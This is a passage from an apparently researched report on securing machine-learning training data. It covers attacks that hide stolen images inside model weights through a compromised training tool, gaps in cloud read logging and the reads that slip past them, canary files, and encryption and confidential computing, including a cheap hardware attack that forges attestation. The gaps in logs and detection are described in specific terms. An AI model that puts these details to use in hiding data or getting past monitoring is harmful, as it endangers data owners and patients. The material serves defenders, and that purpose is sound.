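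Thellier and colleagues also trained new models on the stolen images to test whether the images were still useful to a thief. For the skin images, the new model's AUC was 81.7% without the defence and 51.1% with it. The test is less informative for MIMIC-CXR, where the new model had an AUC of only 50.8% even without the defence, probably because the thief had so few images.

Every defence they tried worked against the other attack, because even small changes to the weights destroyed the hidden data. But their own method left the MIMIC-CXR model unable to recover its accuracy. They suggest that this model's design made it more sensitive to the changes. They also warn that attackers could adapt, and in preliminary tests a modified attack withstood the defences better.

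*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more durable attack, GradLock, which uses a compromised training tool to hide images in a model. At its default setting, it could store about 146 images with a negligible loss of model accuracy and recover them almost perfectly in under a second. The images were less clear but still recognisable after the researchers compressed the model's weights to 8 bits each. They also survived the removal of 30% of the weights and a further round of training.

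That further training changed the weights in very small steps. Thellier and colleagues used a learning rate, which controls the size of each step, up to 1,000 times higher in the first layers. GradLock's survival therefore doesn't show whether its hidden images would withstand the Inria defence.

Kim and colleagues gave the malicious tool to 30 final-year software students and asked them to train a face-recognition model. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part using an AI code-review tool. The students had little experience with deep learning, so a professional team might do better. The result still suggests that an owner shouldn't expect the people who run a training tool to check it.

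The researchers also found that the weights of altered and normal models were statistically similar in most respects. The clearest exception was on Imagenette, a set of everyday photographs, where the spread of the weights fell by about half. An owner with several clean models of the same design might notice a difference that large, but on the other two datasets the spread changed by about a tenth or less.

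Kim and colleagues list trusted research environments and data clean rooms, which are closed workspaces for sensitive data, among the places at risk. Reviewers there typically look for copied files and don't examine what a model's weights might contain. The X-ray firm could reduce the risk by training only with code it has reviewed and pinned to an exact version. If a contractor insists on using its own code, the firm can retrain the model before release, as Thellier and colleagues did, and check that the model still detects fractures.

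## Access logs and the detection of copying

Some thefts will get past access rules and transfer limits, but a data-access log can still record each file the thief reads. The owner may notice the theft from those records or use them later to work out what the thief took.

### Two kinds of log

AWS publishes a sample data-access log entry for a read from S3 Tables, its storage service for tabular data. The entry records the user's name, the key they used, the time to the second, the network address the request came from and the program that sent it. It also includes the file's name and the number of bytes sent out, which was 28,441.

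A log of settings changes records actions such as creating a bucket or editing its policy. If an employee of the X-ray firm opened a bucket to the public by mistake, as happened at WotNot, this log would record who did it and when. But it wouldn't record a thief downloading every scan with a stolen key, because a download doesn't change any settings.

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all log changes to settings by default but leave it to the owner to set up logging of reads. CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log, records actions on buckets by default but not requests for the objects in them, according to *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that read logs are off by default because of their size, except for BigQuery, a database for analysis. Azure generates the entries but discards them until the owner chooses where to send them, according to Microsoft's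 *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*.

### Delay, retention and price

AWS offers two logs of reads, CloudTrail and the server access log, which its *Logging options for Amazon S3* compares. CloudTrail is faster, but AWS charges for each entry, whereas it delivers the server access log to a bucket without charge. The table compares both with their equivalents on Azure and Google Cloud.

| Log of reads | Usual delay | Retention | Price |
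|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes | Until the owner deletes it | $0.10 per 100,000 entries, plus storage |
| AWS server access log | Within a few hours | Until the owner deletes it | Storage only |
| Azure resource log | 3 to 10 minutes | 30 or 31 days included in Azure's log service | About $0.25 per GB if sent to a storage account instead |
| Google Data Access log | Near real time | 30 days included | $0.50 per GiB after the first 50 GiB a month |

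The Azure price is less certain than the rest because it comes from a third-party cost guide, Pump's *Azure Monitor Pricing*. Owners can pay to keep logs longer, up to 12 years on Azure, according to Microsoft's *Azure Monitor pricing*. The free settings logs on AWS and Azure go back 90 days.

Log retention matters most when a thief copies data slowly. Someone who takes 50 GB a day needs 200 days to copy 10 TB, and a log that goes back 30 days would never show more than 1.5 TB of it. An investigator using that log might conclude that most of the dataset was safe.

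### What the logs leave out

Someone may have read a file even if the log has no entry for it. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* states that the server access log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests", although AWS rarely loses entries. Azure also logs requests on a best-effort basis. CloudTrail occasionally delivers the same entry twice, but the duplicates share an identifier, so the owner can remove them before counting reads.

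The services also differ in how they log anonymous requests. CloudTrail records them, and Azure records only the successful ones. Google Cloud's audit logs don't cover public files, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. If the X-ray firm made a bucket public there by mistake, its audit log would have no record of reads made while the files were public. Google recommends a separate usage log for such cases, but the firm would have had to enable it before the mistake.

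Logging also has a gap for the endpoint policies described in the previous section, which stop a compromised training machine from uploading to a thief's bucket. When such a policy blocks a request, AWS sends no log entry to the requester or the bucket's owner, so the firm may never learn that an intruder on its machine tried to send the scans out. AWS can record these refusals in a separate type of log, called network activity events, which is off by default and costs the same per entry as the log of reads.

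An intruder with an administrator's credential could also switch off the logging or delete the files. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* suggests keeping the logs in a separate account, which protects them unless the intruder gets into that account too. Switching off logging changes a setting, so it should appear in the free 90-day history, which continues even after an owner stops or deletes the paid log.

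### A training run and a theft compared

If a 10 TB dataset consists of 10,000 files of 1 GB each, a thief who copies it once makes at least 10,000 read requests. A training run that reads the whole dataset from the bucket three times makes 30,000. An alarm triggered by 20,000 reads a day would flag the training run but not the theft.

The number of log entries is also unreliable, because many download programs split a large file into parts and request each one separately. A single copy downloaded in 10 MB parts would produce a million entries. Adding up the bytes field instead avoids this problem, but the training run still reads three times as much data as the thief.

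The other fields are more useful.

| Field | Scheduled training run | Copy made with the job's stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | 30 TB | 10 TB |
| Times each file is read | 3 | 1 |
| Identity | The training job | The training job |
| Source address | The firm's training machines | Unfamiliar |
| Time | While the job is running | Possibly when no job is running |

If a thief copied the dataset with an annotator's or engineer's key, the identity in the access log would also stand out, because neither normally reads the whole dataset. An owner can detect this by counting how many different files each identity has read over several months. Someone who repeatedly opens the same 200 scans is probably annotating them, but someone who opens 200 new scans every hour through the night may be copying them.

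When someone copies a file to another bucket in Google Cloud, the log entry for the read includes the destination, so the firm can search for buckets it doesn't own. A program can also attach labels, such as a job number, to its requests, and Google stores them in the log. If every training job labels its reads, the firm can look for reads without a label. A thief who knew the scheme could add a false label, but it would have to match a job that was running at the time.

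When a rented Google machine with no public address reads the data, the log gives the machine's internal address as the source if the machine belongs to the same organisation as the data. Otherwise Google replaces the address with a fixed phrase. The owner can't trace the machine from that phrase, but the phrase means that the machine was outside the organisation.

Requests made with signed links are harder to attribute, because the links don't identify who is using them. Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* describes a partial solution. Azure logs a hash of each link's signature, so an owner who gives every recipient a different link and keeps a list of the hashes can tell whose link was used. The X-ray firm could do this for its annotators. It wouldn't have helped much with the link that Microsoft's researchers published on GitHub, since every reader had the same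 one.

The most difficult thief to detect is one who controls the training machine and copies the data during a scheduled job, because the identity, address and time in the access log are then all normal. If the thief fetches the files from the bucket, the log will show an extra read of each file, for example four in a run that should have made three. But if the job began by downloading the dataset to the machine's disk, as SageMaker does by default, the thief can copy it from there without another request to the bucket. The bucket's log will then look normal, and the only evidence will be on the machine or in the records of its outgoing traffic.

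### Logging 500 million small images

Since CloudTrail charges by the entry, the price of logging depends on how the owner has packed the data. For the 10,000 large files, one full reading costs a cent. If the same 10 TB consisted of 500 million images of 20 KB each, one reading would cost

500,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × $0.10 = $500

and a run of three passes would cost $1,500. At the prices AWS lists, summaries of the entries at five-minute intervals would add $150 per pass, and automatic analysis for unusual activity another $150 for each type of analysis.

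The owner also has to store the entries. AWS's sample entry is about 1.5 KB, so 500 million would take up roughly 750 GB, though compression typically shrinks these logs to between a fifth and a tenth of their size. If entries on the other services were the same size, Google Cloud would charge about $325 for one pass and Azure about $190 at Pump's rate.

These sums are small for a company that trains large models, but a research group that runs hundreds of short experiments on the same images might well object to them. CloudTrail would let the group log only part of the bucket. The group could also leave out the training job's reads, which make up nearly all the entries, but the log would then also miss a thief who used the job's stolen key.

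Packing the images into 1 GB archives is a better way to save money. Each archive holds 50,000 images, so the log is much shorter, and training is often faster. But a log entry then shows only which archive somebody opened, so after a partial theft of medical images, the owner might have to warn every patient whose images are in the archive.

### Canaries

A canary is a decoy with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Training jobs don't need to read it, so defenders don't have to distinguish a thief's reads from a training job's.

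The simplest canary for a dataset is a decoy file in the bucket. Training jobs often work from a list of the files they need, and the owner leaves the decoy off that list. A thief who copies the whole bucket also copies the decoy, and the resulting entry in the data-access log triggers an alarm. This catches bulk copying even when the thief uses the job's own key from an approved machine. The owner needs to exempt backup programs and any other approved program that reads every file. The decoy doesn't catch a thief who finds the job's list and follows it, or one who copies the data from the training machine's disk. It also works only if data-access logging is turned on.

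A dataset's owner can leave a decoy key where a thief is likely to look, such as in a configuration file or among the dataset's records, and wait for somebody to try it. On AWS, the decoy should be a working key with no permissions. CloudTrail records requests that fail because a valid key lacks permission, but not requests made with an invented or cancelled key.

The attacker who stole Cursor's agent traces used credentials in them to enter other systems. A decoy credential among the traces might have warned Cursor, but only if the attacker had tried it before causing further damage, and the traces would already have been stolen.

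An owner can also plant invented records, known as canaries, in the data, such as a patient whose email address appears nowhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has obtained the records and used them. Different canaries in each copy would show whether the data came from the labelling contractor, the training bucket or a backup. This method may take months to produce a result, and a buyer who only wants to train a model may never contact anyone. The owner should keep the invented patients out of its own training runs.

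### How well detection works in practice

Uber's own alarms did not detect the October intrusion, and two days passed before its provider reported the theft. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy 10 TB twice in that time. Outsiders also found the exposures at Microsoft, Veritone and 302.ai before the owners acted. These cases can't show how long discovery usually takes, because researchers publicise what they find and companies have little reason to announce thefts they stopped after an alarm.

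Cloud providers sell automatic detection. AWS's CloudTrail Insights measures an account's normal volume of requests and reports unusual changes, including a rise in reads from a bucket. In the example of the 10 TB dataset, this would work only if the theft happened in a quiet period, because 10,000 extra reads might not stand out in an account that normally has 30,000. GuardDuty, another AWS product, also considers who made a request, where it came from and its type, according to AWS. Those are better signs of a stolen key, but AWS's description doesn't show how often GuardDuty detects one.

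*Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (Sabir, Ullah and colleagues, 2020) reviews 92 papers on systems that learn to recognise stolen data leaving a network or computer. Some systems examine the data itself, and others look for unusual behaviour, such as a 20 MB email attachment from a company whose attachments are normally under 10 MB. The papers used 11 measures of performance and a mixture of real, simulated and synthetic test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Sabir and colleagues called for larger and better test datasets, and for detectors that can withstand attackers who deliberately mislead them.

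The review is now useful as a history of the field but is a poor guide to current products. It also dealt mainly with detectors that monitor outgoing traffic and activity on an organisation's own machines. Even those that scored well would miss a direct download from a storage bucket.

A high score can be misleading even for a detector that reads the right log. A detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of legitimate reads would raise 30 false alarms in the training run with 30,000 entries, which one person could check, but 500,000 in a single pass over the 500 million images. Grouping the entries by identity and hour, and classifying each group as a whole, greatly reduces the number of decisions. The useful figures for a detector of this kind are how many alarms a day it raises on normal work and how much data a thief can take before it raises an alarm.

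An owner can measure both the number of false alarms and the response time. The X-ray firm could run a detector over several months of old logs and count the false alarms. It could then copy a harmless dummy dataset from an unfamiliar address, using a test key with the same permissions as the training job's, and time how long somebody takes to respond. The results would apply only to the firm's own network and staff, but the firm doesn't need them to apply elsewhere.

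### Whether logs come too late

One objection to spending money on logs is that they don't stop theft, and for small files this is correct. An entry appears only after the store has sent the file, and nobody can take a copy back from a thief. The X-ray firm's written reports might amount to a few gigabytes, which a thief would copy in under a minute, before any of the logs in the table was likely to raise an alarm.

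A large dataset takes longer to copy, so an alarm can still prevent the theft of most of it. At 1 gigabit per second, copying 10 TB takes about 22 hours. If the log entries arrive after five minutes and somebody cancels the key an hour later, the thief leaves with about 490 GB, or 5% of the data. With ten machines each downloading at that speed, the thief would get nearly half. The server access log takes a few hours to arrive, and ten machines might have finished copying by then.

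A program that cancels the key automatically would save the hour. In the ten-machine version, the loss would fall from nearly half the dataset to about 4%. But the program will act on false alarms, and cancelling a training job's key mid-run can waste expensive computing time. The firm could reserve automatic cancellation for the clearest signs, such as a read of a canary file or a request from outside its approved networks, and have a person check the rest.

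Microsoft recommends a simpler alarm for Azure that goes off when more than 500 GiB leaves a store in a day. It is cheap because Azure measures the total automatically and doesn't charge for it. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief would reach the limit after about 70 minutes. The alarm suits an archived dataset that nobody is using, but on a store used daily for training, it would go off during every large run.

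Logs can also show afterward whether anyone stole exposed data. An owner who finds that a bucket has been public for six months can use a complete log of that period to check which files, if any, strangers read. If the bucket held medical data, the owner might then have to warn only the 40 patients whose files were read, instead of every patient.

An Azure owner who never turned on read logging can still check the measurements that Azure collects automatically and keeps for 90 days. These include the amount of data that left the store and the type of authentication used. If a store holding 10 TB of scans sent out only 2 GB in that time, nobody copied the whole dataset from it during that period. The measurements don't include who read the data or which files they read, so the owner can't tell from them whether those 2 GB were an engineer's test or the complete set of patients' reports.

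## What encryption stops and what it does not

An access log can help an owner discover a theft, but the thief keeps a usable copy. Encryption can make that copy useless if the thief has no key and can't get the storage service to decrypt the files. Whether encryption protects the files therefore depends on where they are decrypted and who must authorize it.

### Four ways to read an encrypted scan

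Suppose a training job at the X-ray firm requests one scan. By default, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud encrypt stored data with a key that the provider manages. Once the store accepts the request, the provider decrypts the scan with that key, and the job receives an ordinary image without needing a key itself.

A customer-managed key is one that the firm controls in the provider's key service, and the storage service uses it to decrypt the scan. AWS requires the requester to have permission to use the key, whereas on Azure and Google Cloud the storage service uses it under its own identity.

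With encryption before upload, the firm encrypts the scan on its own computer and uploads only the encrypted copy. The store never has the key, so when the job requests the scan, the store returns it still encrypted. The job gets the key from the firm and decrypts the scan on the training machine.

In these three arrangements, the scan is readable in the training machine's memory. With confidential computing, the processor also encrypts that memory, using keys that the provider's software can't obtain. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs a report of the measurements, a step called attestation. The firm releases the key to its scans only after checking the report. The machine then downloads an encrypted scan, decrypts it in protected memory and sends it over an encrypted link to the GPUs, the chips that do most of the training computation.

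Confidential computing doesn't protect files in storage, so the last column of the table covers a firm that also encrypts its scans before upload and releases the key only to machines that pass attestation.

### Six situations

"Readable" means that encryption doesn't stop the person from reading the scans, though another control might.

| Situation | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key | Encryption before upload | Confidential computing |
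|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen disk from the store | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Anonymous reader of a public bucket | Readable | Protected on AWS; readable on Azure and Google Cloud | Protected | Protected |
| Stolen credential for the storage but not the key | Readable | Protected on AWS; readable on Azure and Google Cloud | Protected | Protected |
| Stolen credential for both | Readable | Readable | Readable | Protected, unless the thief can forge attestation |
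| Compromised training machine | Readable | Readable | Readable | Readable from inside the machine; protected from its host |
| Insider at the cloud provider | Readable | Readable | Protected in storage; readable during training | Protected, unless the insider can attack the hardware |

Default encryption protects data only if someone steals the disk. Microsoft says it is meant to stop an attacker who removes a hard drive during maintenance and connects it to another computer. That attacker bypasses the storage service and finds only encrypted data. But the service decrypts files for every request it accepts, even an anonymous one to a public bucket. Azure encrypts all stored data by default, and this did not protect the 22.72 TB that 302.ai left public. Data that a company describes after a breach as "encrypted at rest" may therefore still have been readable to the thief.

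Microsoft warns that a machine can write data from its memory to a swap file, a crash dump or a log. A scan that the firm encrypted before upload could therefore end up in readable form on the disk of a training machine or a laptop, unless the disk has its own encryption.

### Who needs permission to use the key

Encrypting files with a customer-managed key on AWS can protect them if somebody makes their bucket public by mistake. AWS requires valid credentials for every request for such a file, and an anonymous reader has none. On AWS's help forum, in *How to make S3 bucket with CMK public?*, a customer who wanted the public to read such files was told that this was impossible but that the default encryption would allow it. AWS also shows how to give the bucket and the key different administrators, so that neither administrator alone can open the data to outsiders.

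The same type of key gives much less protection on the other two services. Google Cloud says that a requester reads the file as usual, and a "service agent" belonging to the storage service decrypts it. Only the agent needs permission to use the key. Microsoft says that Azure's storage service similarly sends the request to unlock the key. A thief whose credential covers only storage can therefore read the scans, and so can an anonymous reader if the bucket is public.

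The key is still useful there because, if the firm discovers a theft in progress, it can disable the key and stop all further reads, including those of its own training jobs. On Google Cloud, a thief with enough permissions could still list the files and delete them, because the customer's key doesn't encrypt file names. The firm should therefore keep patients' names out of them.

Even on AWS, requiring a separate key permission doesn't stop a thief who steals the training job's credential, because the job needs permission to use both the storage and the key. The separate permission helps when the stolen credential belongs to someone who never needs to open a scan, such as a storage administrator.

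With confidential computing, the thief would also need a machine that passes attestation. This protection disappears if the firm gives the same key to annotators so they can view the scans at home, because a thief could steal the key from one of them.

### The training machine and the provider's staff

Confidential computing doesn't stop an infected package, such as the compromised version of LiteLLM, because the package would run inside the protected machine. Attestation may not detect it either, because the hardware measures the software present at launch and not packages that the job downloads later. If the infected package was already in the software that the firm approved, the machine would still pass attestation.

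The protection works against an intruder on the host, the physical computer on which the provider runs its customers' virtual machines. Without it, a provider that controls the host can easily inspect or copy training data, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. Encrypting the scans before upload keeps the provider's storage staff from reading them, but the firm exposes them again if it trains on the provider's ordinary machines. It could avoid this by training on its own machines.

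A customer-managed key offers less protection from insiders at the storage provider than its name suggests. The provider's software still decrypts the data, and the storage service briefly holds an unencrypted data key each time it does so. An insider would have to get past the provider's internal controls, which may well be strict, but wouldn't have to break any encryption.

### The cost of holding the key

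An owner who takes control of a key can also lose the data by losing the key. If the X-ray firm destroys a key version on Google Cloud, nobody can ever download the files encrypted with it again. On Azure, disabling a key cuts off every service that depends on it. Disabling the key doesn't affect a copy restored from a backup to another vault, so the firm has to protect its key backups as carefully as the original.

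Replacing a key takes more work than switching to a new version. Google Cloud encrypts new files with the new version and keeps the old one for existing files. To stop using the old version, the firm would have to rewrite all two million scans.

Key requests can also become expensive. The research group from the previous section could generate 500 million requests to AWS's key service by reading each of its 500 million small images once. AWS offers a bucket-level key that reduces the cost of these requests by up to 99%, but the key service's log entries then identify the bucket instead of the individual file. The group would need a data-access log to see which images a thief had read.

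Encrypting data before upload is less convenient. The store can't search the radiologists' reports, and it can't detect duplicate scans, because good encryption makes identical files look different. The firm has to search the reports and remove duplicate scans before encrypting, or on a machine that has the key. Labelling is also harder, because an annotator's browser can't display an encrypted scan from the bucket without added software to decrypt it.

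An ordinary training program can't learn from encrypted images, so every machine that trains on them needs the key or a readable copy.

### How much confidential computing slows training

The best recent measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares the same training jobs with and without protection on one computer with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. The table shows the time for one training step. The mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each input.

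| Model | Unprotected | Confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

With a 13% overhead, a ten-day training run would take a little over 11 days. The GPUs calculate as fast as before, and the delay comes from encrypting the data they exchange. Training requires more of this exchange than answering users does, which is why Asad and Grunseid found an overhead of only 1% to 3% for well-configured models in use. Budgeting for training with that lower figure would underestimate the time needed.

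Loading the dataset is a smaller problem. The encrypted link to each GPU carries about 10 GB per second, so the X-ray firm's 20 TB could reach one GPU in about 33 minutes, or eight GPUs in about four minutes if split equally among them.

The measurements cover only one computer, but developers train the largest models on many. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between the network and the GPUs, so data takes a slower route through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. They also work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, although they published the unfavourable 8-bit result and the times used to calculate every percentage.

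Lee and colleagues had earlier found much larger slowdowns, with training on four GPUs taking 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Each GPU had to perform 4(*n* − 1) encryption and authentication operations for every exchange among *n* GPUs. With four GPUs and 142 exchanges per training step, GPT-2-XL needed 1,704 operations per GPU in each step. Combining the data into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

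NVIDIA had not yet released the software for confidential training across several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code to imitate it. The imitation was close to the real hardware on a single GPU, but they couldn't check it on several. The 2026 results from real hardware are a better guide for anyone buying a system now.

### Attacks on confidential hardware

Someone with physical access to a confidential machine can defeat its protection cheaply. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build equipment for less than $1,000, which they placed between a server's memory and its processor to observe the encrypted traffic. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values.

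Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an Intel machine's attestation key, even though the machine had fully trusted status. With the key, they could sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work with no protection.

For a dataset's owner, the false reports are more dangerous than the observed traffic. If the X-ray firm's key service accepts a false report, it releases the key to the whole dataset, so the attacker doesn't have to capture 20 TB of scans as they pass through memory. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted files, but an insider at the provider or a thief with a storage credential may already have one. The forged report could come from a machine anywhere, including one the attacker owns.

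Existing processors won't get a fix. Intel has indicated that it can't change their memory encryption with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. AMD rules out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because its product is not designed to resist physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position.

The attacker has to install the device, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes is harder in a well-guarded data centre. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a provider's remote administrators than against a technician who can open the server, and the firm still has to trust the provider's physical security. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the firm can reduce the risk by releasing its key only to specific processors known to be in secure buildings, so that a forged report from a machine elsewhere would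 fail.

Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with AMD's current form of confidential computing. The attacker needs full control of the host, including its firmware, which some of a provider's administrators might have. The attack recovers a secret built into the chip and lets the attacker forge a report for any firmware version, so a report showing the latest updates doesn't prove that the machine is safe. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, so a cautious owner would refuse to release keys to that generation and ask for a newer one.

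### The 2025 guidance on AI data security

In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*, which recommends ten practices, several of them about encryption. The agencies advise owners to encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing, and to use storage devices that meet the American standard FIPS 140-3. They also recommend secure enclaves, the kind of protected environment that confidential computing provides.

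The advice on certified storage devices covers disk theft. Encryption in transit protects against network eavesdropping, which isn't one of the six situations. For stolen credentials, the agencies recommend access controls, but their encryption advice doesn't cover who should be allowed to use the key. An owner could encrypt everything in storage with the default settings and still lose the dataset to anyone with a credential for the bucket. The advice would be stronger if the agencies recommended a separate permission for the key and explained that some cloud services don't check for that permission when someone reads the data.

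Secure enclaves are meant to protect data from an insider at the provider. The agencies published this advice five months before AMD's bulletin on the hardware attack, so an owner who follows it now should also restrict which processors can receive the key.

The guidance's three detailed risk sections cover the data supply chain, deliberately corrupted data, and drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives). Theft is not its main subject. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the guidance to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Many of these organisations use AI systems without training large models of their own.

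Two of the agencies' other suggestions help where encryption can't. Data masking replaces sensitive details with realistic invented ones before training. An intruder on the training machine would then find false names in the radiologists' reports, though the scans would still be real. Federated learning trains a model on several datasets without gathering them in one place. The X-ray firm could leave the scans at the hospitals and collect only the model updates from each hospital's training. Those updates can reveal some of the images, but an intruder on one hospital's machine could not copy the scans held by the others.

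## How often training datasets are exposed or stolen

No public source appears to count exposures or thefts of training datasets. MITRE's ATLAS comes closest, but its eleven case studies for AML.T0025 include only one stolen training dataset, which a red team took with the owner's permission. Breach reports combine training datasets with other stolen data, and incident databases depend on news reports.

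The steps that lead to a publicly known theft still give a partial answer. Someone leaves a store open, an outsider finds it and copies the files, the files include training data, and the public hears about it. For cloud storage buckets, researchers have measured how many are open, how quickly outsiders find them and, less thoroughly, how often outsiders copy the files. There are no published figures for how many open stores contain training data or what share of thefts becomes public. Thefts that use stolen credentials don't require an open store and are harder to count.

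*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) separates three kinds of evidence that are easy to mix up: companies' disclosures of incidents, security vendors' measurements and peer-reviewed research. It cites the vendor GitGuardian, which found 23.8 million passwords and keys in code that people published on GitHub in 2024. That figure is a count of opportunities for theft. In June of that year, Hugging Face reported an intrusion, disclosing that it had detected unauthorised access to credentials stored on its platform.

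### How many buckets are open

There is no public list of all buckets, so a scanner has to guess their names or collect names that have leaked, for example through records of DNS, the internet's address lookup system. It then queries the cloud provider to check whether each bucket exists and whether anyone can list its files. The result depends heavily on which names the scanner tries.

An early academic scan for storage buckets, by Continella and colleagues (2018), guessed names by altering random strings of three or four characters or adding words to them. In *Stratosphere*, Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) rebuilt that scanner and found that more than 99% of the bucket names it guessed correctly had only three or four characters, while 98% of the buckets in their DNS records had longer names. Buckets with sensitive files or unsafe permissions tended to have more complex names, so the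 older method missed many of them.

Cable and colleagues trained programs on leaked bucket names to guess the kinds of names people choose. They found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba using these guesses and names from DNS records and other sources. Anyone could list the files in about 173,000 of them, or 8%, although the paper gives 13%. In 10.6% of these public buckets, file names suggested sensitive contents, such as private keys or copies of databases. That was about five times the share in the 2018 study.

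*What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), the newest census, uses an index from March 2026 and counts 535,480 listable buckets on five cloud services, containing 19.6 billion files. More than two-thirds of the buckets were on AWS, even though AWS blocks public access to new buckets by default. The census doesn't separate buckets exposed by mistake from those opened on purpose, such as to serve images on a website, and Zukas describes most of the files as mundane. The publisher, Mysterium VPN, sells a privacy service and uses the results to promote it.

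Cyble (2025), a security company, had earlier reported more than 200 billion exposed files on seven services, ten times as many as Zukas. But according to TechNadu, Cyble's scan covered just over 660,000 buckets, about a quarter more than Zukas's. The average bucket held roughly 300,000 files in Cyble's count and 37,000 in Zukas's. A few very large buckets could explain the difference, or the companies may have counted files differently. The number of buckets is therefore the more reliable measure, and it was above half a million in both counts.

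The scanners worked from different lists of names, so we can't conclude from their counts that the number of open buckets tripled between 2021 and 2026. The counts also leave out open databases and tools such as Ray.

Scans of AI apps have found much higher rates. In January 2026, the Firehound project reported that 196 of the 198 apps it had scanned were exposing data. That rate applies to AI apps in general only if those 198 were typical. Also, an app's database probably holds users' messages and account details, as Chat & Ask AI's did, rather than a training dataset.

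### How quickly outsiders find them

The best measurements come from decoy storage buckets. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues opened 112 of them on S3 in February 2022 and monitored them for six months. Each held the same nine files, including a fake client list and a private key. Within 40 minutes, someone had listed the files in one of the buckets.

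A bucket's name greatly affected how many visitors it had. The table shows the average number of different network addresses that contacted each type of bucket over the six months.

| Type of name | Addresses per bucket |
|---|---|
| Company, such as Tesla | 195 |
| University | 134 |
| Government body | 100 |
| Sensitive word, such as "passport" | 44 |
| Random characters, leaked online by the researchers | 6 |
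| Control names that were hard to guess | 1 |

In a second experiment, the researchers named 120 buckets after 60 large American companies and left them open for a month. Buckets named after technology companies drew 28 addresses each on average, compared with 16 for healthcare companies. The two named after NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, drew 44 each. An AI developer that puts its own name on an open bucket should therefore expect strangers to find it soon.

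A random name would make the X-ray firm's bucket much harder to find, but closing the bucket to public access would protect the data far better. The name may appear in published code or in a signed link, and the firm can't easily change it afterwards.

Some visitors were probably looking for rewards. Buckets named after companies that invite reports of security flaws drew about 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for the others. Such visitors can help an owner, because the cloud provider may take a long time to send a warning. Amazon warned Izhikevich and colleagues about only four of their 232 decoys. In the earlier study by Cable and colleagues, strangers contacted the decoys within 24 hours, but Amazon took four months to send a warning.

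### How often they copy the files

Most visitors to the decoys only checked that a bucket existed or listed its files. In the six-month experiment, just over 700 addresses tried to download something. Izhikevich and colleagues report this as 6% of all addresses, but their total of 6,567 addresses would make it 11%.

The first successful download came after 27 days, and the average time to a first download was 78 days. Nobody downloaded anything from the control buckets. An owner who closes a bucket within a few days therefore has a fair chance, but no guarantee, that nobody has copied the files. In the second experiment, somebody had downloaded a document and tried to use it by day 16.

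That document contained login details for a decoy server and a false claim that the server held the key to the encrypted files in the bucket. Copies of the document went to 182 addresses, and eight people or groups then made a total of more than 3,000 attempts to log in. Three tried all 1,000 possible versions of the password. One of the other five used the network of NetSPI, a company that tests other companies' security, so an unauthorised login attempt doesn't always come from a criminal.

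These results are weak evidence of how often large datasets are stolen. The decoy files were small enough to download out of curiosity, whereas copying 20 TB of scans takes planning and enough storage to hold them. But a real dataset from a well-known AI laboratory might attract more determined thieves than a fake client list. No published experiment appears to have used a decoy that looked like a large training dataset.

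Cable and colleagues also searched real buckets for identical messages that outsiders had left in many of them to warn the owners that anyone could write to them. They found such messages in 4,769 buckets, or about 3% of the public ones, so outsiders had found and altered at least that many. The search couldn't detect copying, because a download leaves no file behind. After a warning appeared, 46% of owners went on uploading files to the same bucket, in one case eight years later. Owners who overlook such a warning are unlikely to notice a download.

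Thieves who collect credentials act much faster, but often want something other than data. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers offering files that seemed to contain cloud credentials. Over six days, one operator took 53 AWS keys and tried to use each within ten seconds of taking it to run the cheapest AI model on Amazon's Bedrock service.

This can be very profitable. Greig reports that investigators at Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges on victims' AI accounts in a single day. A count of credentials stolen from AI companies would therefore greatly overstate the number of thieves looking for datasets. However, the same key might also open a storage bucket, so a thief who came for computing power could take the data as well.

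### The Dragos experiment

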